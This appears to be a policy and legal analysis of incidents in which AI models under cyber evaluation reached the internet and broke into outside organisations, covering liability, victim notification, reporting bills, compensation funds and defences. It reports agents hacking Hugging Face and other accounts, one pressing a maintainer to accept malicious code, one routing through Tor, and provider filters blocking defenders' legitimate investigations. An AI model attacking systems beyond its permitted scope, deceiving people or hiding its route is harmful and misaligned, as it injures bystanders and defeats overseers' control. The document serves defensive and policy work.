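A contract can decide which company ultimately pays and require the contractor to carry insurance. It can't take away the right to sue from a shop harmed by the test, because the shop never signed it. A vague contract mostly creates a second dispute, between the companies. Anthropic and Irregular misunderstood each other about internet access, so in a lawsuit each could have blamed the other while the victim waited for compensation.

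Both law firms advise companies to record their decisions about safeguards. Cohen and colleagues think a written risk analysis can be an effective defence against a claim of recklessness. The same analysis can also be strong evidence for the victim if it shows that staff identified a risk and went ahead without dealing with it.

A court could reduce a victim's award if the victim had been careless with its security, leaving it to bear part of the loss. Claude got into some companies through weak passwords and exposed credentials.

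Suing a government evaluator is harder, and how hard depends on the country where the victim sues. In Britain, the Crown Proceedings Act 1947 lets people sue the government for its employees' negligence, so AISI has no general immunity. An American victim would struggle to sue AISI in an American court. In 2017 a federal appeals court dismissed a claim that Ethiopia had infected a Maryland man's computer with spyware, because part of the alleged wrong took place abroad. A claim over a British test that accidentally reached a computer in Maryland could face the same objection.

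The US government allows some negligence claims against it, but not those based on its employees' policy judgments. Officials could argue that giving a model internet access was such a judgment, but not easily if they had ignored a binding rule requiring them to verify that the test was isolated. Binding rules on containment would therefore help victims in court as well as prevent accidents. The government is also generally not liable for its independent contractors' negligence, so it could shift much of the risk onto a contractor with little money.

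| Who was harmed | Likely defendant | Most promising claim | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | OpenAI | Negligence in restarting the tests | Mostly financial losses; some credentials were already public |
| Companies reached from Irregular's tests | Irregular and the developer | Negligence in not checking the connection | Hard-to-prove losses; some had weak security |
| The maintainer whom AISI's agent tried to deceive | UK government | Negligence | Refused the code, so lost little except time |
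| GitHub | UK government | Breach of its terms | Small losses |

### Whether a duty to test would excuse an accident

A contractor might argue that it ran the test only because the law required it. This shouldn't help in the example, because a legal duty to test a model doesn't require leaving it connected to the internet. English courts excuse harm that unavoidably results from doing what a statute requires, but not harm caused by carelessness in doing it.

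The defence would be stronger if officials had specified the set-up. American law protects some contractors that follow precise federal specifications, so if the government had told a contractor to allow internet access, the contractor might escape liability. If the government were also immune, the shop would get no compensation.

A mandate could also undermine strict liability, under which a victim can recover damages without proving fault. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, exempts people who are legally required to carry on a dangerous activity. Congress could avoid this by stating in any mandate that carrying out a required test is no defence to an outsider's claim.

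### Payment without proof of fault

Ohm wants Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, Calo says courts are unlikely to impose strict liability under current law if they see AI as socially useful. American courts reserve it mainly for activities, such as blasting, that stay very dangerous even when people take reasonable care. The break-in at the shop would not easily qualify, because a basic check would have prevented it.

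Strict liability would make the most difference when a careful evaluator has an accident. If a model escapes through an unknown flaw in a well-designed sandbox, a negligence claim would probably fail and the victim would bear the loss. It seems fairer to make the evaluator pay, because it chose to run the test and can insure against an escape, while the victim didn't know about the test.

The main argument against strict liability is that it could discourage useful tests. Suppose a careful test has a 1% chance of causing $2 million of damage to outsiders, an expected cost of $20,000. Before counting that damage, the test is worth $100,000 to society, but the developer gains only $10,000 of this. Under negligence law, the developer runs the test because it took care and so would not have to pay for an accident. Strict liability would add $20,000 in expected damages, leaving the developer with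 an expected loss of $10,000, so it would skip the test even though society would be $80,000 better off with it.

Strict liability suits compulsory tests better than voluntary ones, because a developer that must test cannot skip the test to avoid liability. If testing stays voluntary, a government could still apply strict liability but subsidise the insurance, so that victims get paid and careful evaluators keep testing.

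Whoever commissions the test should have to pay for the harm. In the example, the developer would pay and could then recover the money from the contractor under their contract. The shop wouldn't have to work out which of them misconfigured the connection. For AISI's July test, the British government would pay, since the developers only supplied the models. This rule would also protect small contractors and non-profits from claims that could bankrupt them, although the contract would need to make them bear enough of the cost to keep them careful.

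### Protection for careful evaluators

An older safe harbour proposal, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), asked developers to promise not to sue people who tested released models in good faith or suspend their accounts. At the time, companies' terms of service banned much independent testing of their models, and some researchers feared lawsuits or the loss of their accounts. The promise would have protected researchers from developers, but it would not have helped a bystander harmed by a test or stopped the bystander from suing.

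A safe harbour for cyber evaluations would instead protect evaluators that met a published standard for containment, scope and monitoring. Ohio has done something similar since 2018, giving businesses that follow a recognised cybersecurity framework a defence against some lawsuits over data breaches. Evaluators would have a clear reason to meet the standard and would know in advance what they had to do to be protected. They might also be more open about accidents, particularly if a law like Hawley and Murphy's bill had made their staff worry about prison.

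Full protection would be unfair to the shop, because its losses are the same whether or not the contractor followed the standard. A standard can also go out of date between one model and the next, and an evaluator protected from lawsuits would have less reason to do more than the standard required. A better rule would protect careful evaluators from criminal charges and punitive damages but still make them pay for the harm. They should lose the protection if they delay telling the victim or fail to keep the logs. The contractor in the example wouldn't qualify, because any sensible standard would have required it to check the connection.

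## What can be done for affected organisations and individuals

People and organisations that a test has harmed or targeted first need to be told about it, because a right to compensation is of little use to an organisation that doesn't know a model broke into it. They then need evidence and help with repairs. Many more organisations have had no contact with any test but run systems that the latest models could probably break into. They need better defences before criminals get models as capable as the ones tested.

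### How victims found out

Hugging Face detected the break-in without outside help. Its monitoring system uses a language model to sort security alerts, and a pattern among the alerts revealed it, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company told law enforcement and announced the break-in publicly on 16 July, when it still didn't know whose agents were responsible.

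OpenAI also didn't know at first that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. The software developer Simon Willison gives the sequence of events in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. On 16 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI. Four days later it asked for help cancelling some Hugging Face credentials that it had found while investigating its own network. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that its own agents were the attackers.

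Other victims of those agents depended more on OpenAI to tell them about the breaches. OpenAI reported on 28 July that agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services, and a few more accounts in other evaluations. It promised to notify the services' owners directly, but *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) noted that OpenAI had not disclosed the services' names. Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, confirmed that agents had hacked one of the company's customers, according to *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (Axios, 2026).

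Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, identified three affected organisations the next day and notified them on 27 July. The two it reached had noticed nothing, and it was still trying to contact the third on 30 July. The earliest case dated from April, so at least one organisation had probably gone about three months without knowing. PyPI's security systems automatically removed Mythos 5's malicious package, but 15 systems had already run it. Anthropic counted only one of those systems' owners among the three affected organisations.

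After its own security alert on 28 July, AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had interacted with. One was the maintainer whom the agent had pressed to accept malicious code. The maintainer had already refused, but had little way of knowing that the strangers asking for approval were part of a British government test.

### What the law requires companies to report

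AI incident laws mostly require developers to notify a government, while data breach laws mostly require the hacked company to notify its customers. Neither clearly requires an evaluator whose model hacks a company to notify that company.

| Rule | Deadline | Who receives the report | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, under the Code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No notice to the victim |
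| EU data protection law | 72 hours where feasible | Data protection regulator; individuals if the risk to them is high | Relies on the hacked company knowing |
| California: SB 53 | 15 days | State emergency office | Covers few incidents without deaths, injuries or catastrophic damage |
| New York: RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | State office | Similar to California |
| US state breach laws | Varies; 30 days in California | People whose data leaked | Relies on the hacked company knowing |
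| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | 15 days | Department of Homeland Security | Exempts structured testing |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Seven days | Commerce Department | No notice to the victim |

Breach laws put the duty to report on whoever holds the data because they were written for intruders who are criminals and will stay silent. An evaluator whose model hacks a company, by contrast, can be identified and contacted, and has a full record of what the model did. If the evaluator says nothing, the company's reporting deadline never starts, and the customers whose data the model copied don't hear about the breach.

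California's law covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It excludes deception in evaluations designed to bring it out. The July U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act is broader, because its definition of a critical safety incident includes any "loss of control" of a frontier model, even if nobody is killed or injured.

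### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the attack. The bill would require large AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a serious incident. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports penalties of up to $2 million a day for breaking the rules and $20 million a day for defying an order.

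The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) requires reports on events such as a loss of control, or unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. But its definition covers only events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill says that red-teaming, which means attacking or provoking a system to find its faults, takes place in a controlled environment, so a lawyer could argue that a test stops being red-teaming once the model gets out. But the phrase "other structured testing" has no such limit, and ExploitGym was plainly a structured test. The government's power to order a shutdown depends on the same definition, so it might not have applied to OpenAI's agents.

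The sponsors may not have thought of this case. The draft is dated 13 July, before either company had said anything publicly, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just before Hugging Face breach, AI kill switch bill was introduced* (2026). By 6 August, Lieu was citing "unauthorized hacks of other companies" as the reason to pass the bill that year (*AI kill switch bill*, Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026), although the bill as drafted might exempt those hacks.

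Officials could not easily fix the exemption later, because the bill would let CISA revise which companies and systems it covers, but not which incidents. Congress could fix it by adding one sentence that ends the exemption as soon as a model acts on a system or person outside the test. Congress would still need to decide what to do about evaluators, since the bill covers only companies that earn at least $500 million a year from the technology. Irregular would almost certainly fall below that threshold, and AISI would not be covered because it sells nothing.

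### A better reporting bill

Moran had introduced a more useful bill for these cases a month earlier. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would require developers of designated models to report within seven days if a model tries to gain unauthorised access, deceive its operators or evade their control. Behaviour would be exempt only if it appears solely because an evaluation was designed to elicit it, the model isn't in production, and the behaviour doesn't suggest that the model would act similarly in production. ExploitGym was designed to elicit exploits of specified software, not an attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack.

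The bill also covers some near misses, including serious harm that was prevented only by "the conduct of a third party". The maintainer's refusal fits that description well, although the harm would have had to pose a serious risk to national security or public safety. Anthropic, as the developer of Mythos 5, would have had to report the incident once it learned of it, but AISI, which ran the test, would not.

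Victims would get little directly from these reports. To encourage developers to be candid, the bill exempts the reports from freedom of information laws and bars their use as evidence against the developer. A victim could still sue using other evidence, but would first have to know there was something to look for. Congress could keep the reports confidential and still require the developer to send each victim a short factual notice.

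### Notice and evidence

A deadline for telling victims would have limited benefit if it ran only from the time the evaluator discovered the problem. Anthropic gave notice three days after discovery, about the 72 hours that EU data protection law allows. Nearly all the delay came before discovery, because nobody was looking for the problem.

A better rule would also set a deadline for checking whether a model had contacted systems it wasn't permitted to. After each run, the evaluator's software could compare every outside address the model contacted with the list of permitted ones. If evaluators had been required to do this within a day and notify victims within three more, the organisation affected in April would have heard in days instead of months. The check would miss some harm done through permitted services, such as messages on GitHub, so someone would still have to read the transcripts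 of runs that used those services. Both House bills set deadlines for telling the government but not for telling victims.

Victims also need the evaluator's logs. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to help it reconstruct the attack, but a small business may have almost none. The business would want to know when the model got in, which accounts it used, what it read, copied or changed, and whether it left a way back in. OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's investigation, which is a good precedent.

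*Reps. Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, says the two want companies to preserve forensic records "so we actually learn from failures". But their bill would require a company to keep a model's weights and activity data only after an emergency order, and it gives victims no right to see them. Evaluators have some good reasons to withhold parts of a transcript, which may reveal trade secrets, a working exploit or another victim's data. But they could usually remove the model's reasoning and give victims the commands it ran.

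A victim will want the evaluator to delete its copies of stolen passwords and customer records, but a court or an investigator may need them as evidence. An outside firm could hold a sealed copy until the victim agrees to have it destroyed.

### Paying for repairs without a lawsuit

Lawsuits over purely financial losses are slow and uncertain, so a government could require whoever commissioned the test to pay immediately for investigators and repairs. In the hypothetical case of the online shop, that would cover $80,000 of the $230,000 loss. The shop wouldn't have to find money for a forensic team in the week its website was down, and it could still seek compensation for its lost sales. Neither House bill includes such a payment requirement, compulsory insurance or a compensation fund.

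Insurance has a precedent in European bank testing, where outside testers must carry it. An insurer would also have a reason to ask whether anyone had checked the test environment's internet connection. But insurance pays only when somebody identifies the test that caused the harm, and policies often exclude losses that are very large or caused deliberately.

A fund could compensate victims of cyber evaluations who cannot recover their losses from a company, either because the contractor has gone bankrupt or because the evidence points to a test but not to a particular company. It could be modelled on Britain's Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates people injured by uninsured or untraced drivers and is paid for by a levy on motor insurers.

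The levy could be small. Anthropic's July review found three affected organisations in 141,006 runs, or about one per 47,000 runs. If each lost as much as the invented shop, the cost would be about $4.90 a run ($230,000 ÷ 47,000). If the search had missed nine out of every ten victims, the cost would be about $49 a run. These figures are not a reliable guide to rare, very large losses, such as damage to a hospital network, so a fund would need a cap on each payment or a government guarantee for disasters. Evaluators with poor containment should pay more, to give them a reason to improve it.

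### A contact point and marks on test traffic

Anthropic had trouble reaching one victim, and OpenAI was slow to recognise its own attack. Both cases suggest that evaluators and victims need a service that helps them find each other. A victim could submit the addresses and file names it had seen, and developers would have to check them against their logs. Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, and with such a service OpenAI might have recognised the attack as its own that day.

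Existing proposals only come close to this. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a voluntary hub for reporting AI incidents, modelled partly on the confidential system through which American pilots report safety problems. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* describes a bill that would have NIST set up a voluntary reporting programme and a national database of AI flaws. Both would help people learn from failures, but matching a victim to a test within hours would need staff on call and a requirement that developers respond.

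Evaluators could also make their traffic identifiable by sending it through published IP addresses, as some companies that scan the internet for research already do. If all cyber evaluations did this, a company that spotted an intruder could look up the address and find the evaluator's emergency number in minutes. This would have worked best for the connections that Irregular left open, because the models using them had no need to hide their route.

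Marking evaluation traffic would have worked badly against an agent trying to get around restrictions. OpenAI's agents attacked from a Modal customer's application, and AISI's agent used Tor. The network would therefore have to add the mark, since the model can't be trusted to, and block traffic leaving by any other route. Defenders should also treat marked traffic as hostile until they have spoken to the evaluator. Otherwise a criminal could get past them by copying a mark that is easy to forge, such as a label in a web request.

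### Early access and the clearinghouse

The most useful thing a cyber evaluation can give organisations unaffected by testing is time to prepare. Trusted partners can get some of that time through early access under Executive Order 14409. According to the Federal Register text, the order also directs CISA to help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". But the order gives nobody a right to this help.

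The order also created Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws, which the administration launched on 14 July. It is based in the Treasury and was already operating when officials announced it, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* describes it as sharing information between government agencies, critical infrastructure companies and open-source partners.

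Under the order, the clearinghouse coordinates the search for flaws so that organisations don't duplicate each other's work, checks that reported flaws are real, and decides which ones need fixing first. Volunteers who maintain open-source software benefit a good deal from this checking, because AI tools can produce far more reports than these volunteers have time to read. Cyber evaluations could also supply the clearinghouse with information if a law required every evaluator to report the flaws that models find, as Irregular already does.

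A patch protects only those who install it, and AI models are shortening the time they have to do so. *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) recounts that in May, Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, which uses known flaws. This was the best result among the models ExploitGym's creators tested. By July, OpenAI's models had collectively solved 700 of the tasks at least once. The figures aren't directly comparable because OpenAI's comes from many more attempts, but an attacker can also make many attempts.

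The clearinghouse would have prevented few of Claude's intrusions, because a software maker can't patch a customer's weak password or a page that requires no login.

### Basic defences

After its incident, AISI urged organisations to be careful with code from outsiders, make their boards responsible for cybersecurity, and sign up to Early Warning, a free NCSC service that alerts them to signs of trouble on their networks. It also wants them to require Cyber Essentials throughout their supply chains. This British certificate covers firewalls, secure settings, control of user accounts, protection against malware and prompt updates.

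Much of this would have helped against the models in the tests. Control of user accounts, for example, deals with weak passwords. The security company that Mythos 5 reached had a different weakness. Its scanner treated new packages as safe to install and held credentials worth stealing. An organisation that has to open suspicious code should use an isolated machine with nothing valuable on it. A member of the public did roughly that with the code from AISI's agent and came to no harm.

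Cyber Essentials is a minimum, and part of it already looks dated. It gives organisations 14 days to install fixes for serious flaws, but in its December warning the NCSC called for patching within hours. Small organisations often can't move that fast without automatic updates, which occasionally break things, though for most of them that is now a smaller risk than patching late.

### Models that will help during an attack

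When Hugging Face staff tried to use the leading commercial AI models to investigate the attack on the company, the providers' filters blocked their requests. The requests contained the attackers' commands and code, and the filters could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one. The company switched to the open-weight model GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the company did not have to send the stolen credentials in the logs outside its systems.

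Willison considers this the strongest case yet that limits on commercial models are hurting defenders, since attackers can use open-weight models with few or no restrictions. The incident is better evidence that the limits hurt defenders than that attackers can avoid them, because OpenAI had switched off the agents' filters for a test, which a criminal couldn't get it to do. Hugging Face said it was not arguing against safety measures on hosted models.

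It advised choosing and checking a capable model before an attack, and being able to run it in-house. Valeska Bloch of the law firm Allens gives boards similar advice, and also recommends rehearsing for an attack that moves at machine speed (Bloch, in *AI models broke out and attacked a third party*). This is realistic for a bank, but a village clinic has neither the hardware nor the staff to run a model in-house, and would do better with a security firm that keeps one ready for many clients.

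OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme after the attack and invited other defenders to apply. An organisation already under attack cannot wait for an application to be approved, so developers should approve incident response firms and national cyber agencies in advance and let them give victims access within minutes. Some attackers would pose as victims. Developers could limit that danger by letting emergency users ask what hostile code does and how to remove it, while blocking requests to write new attacks.
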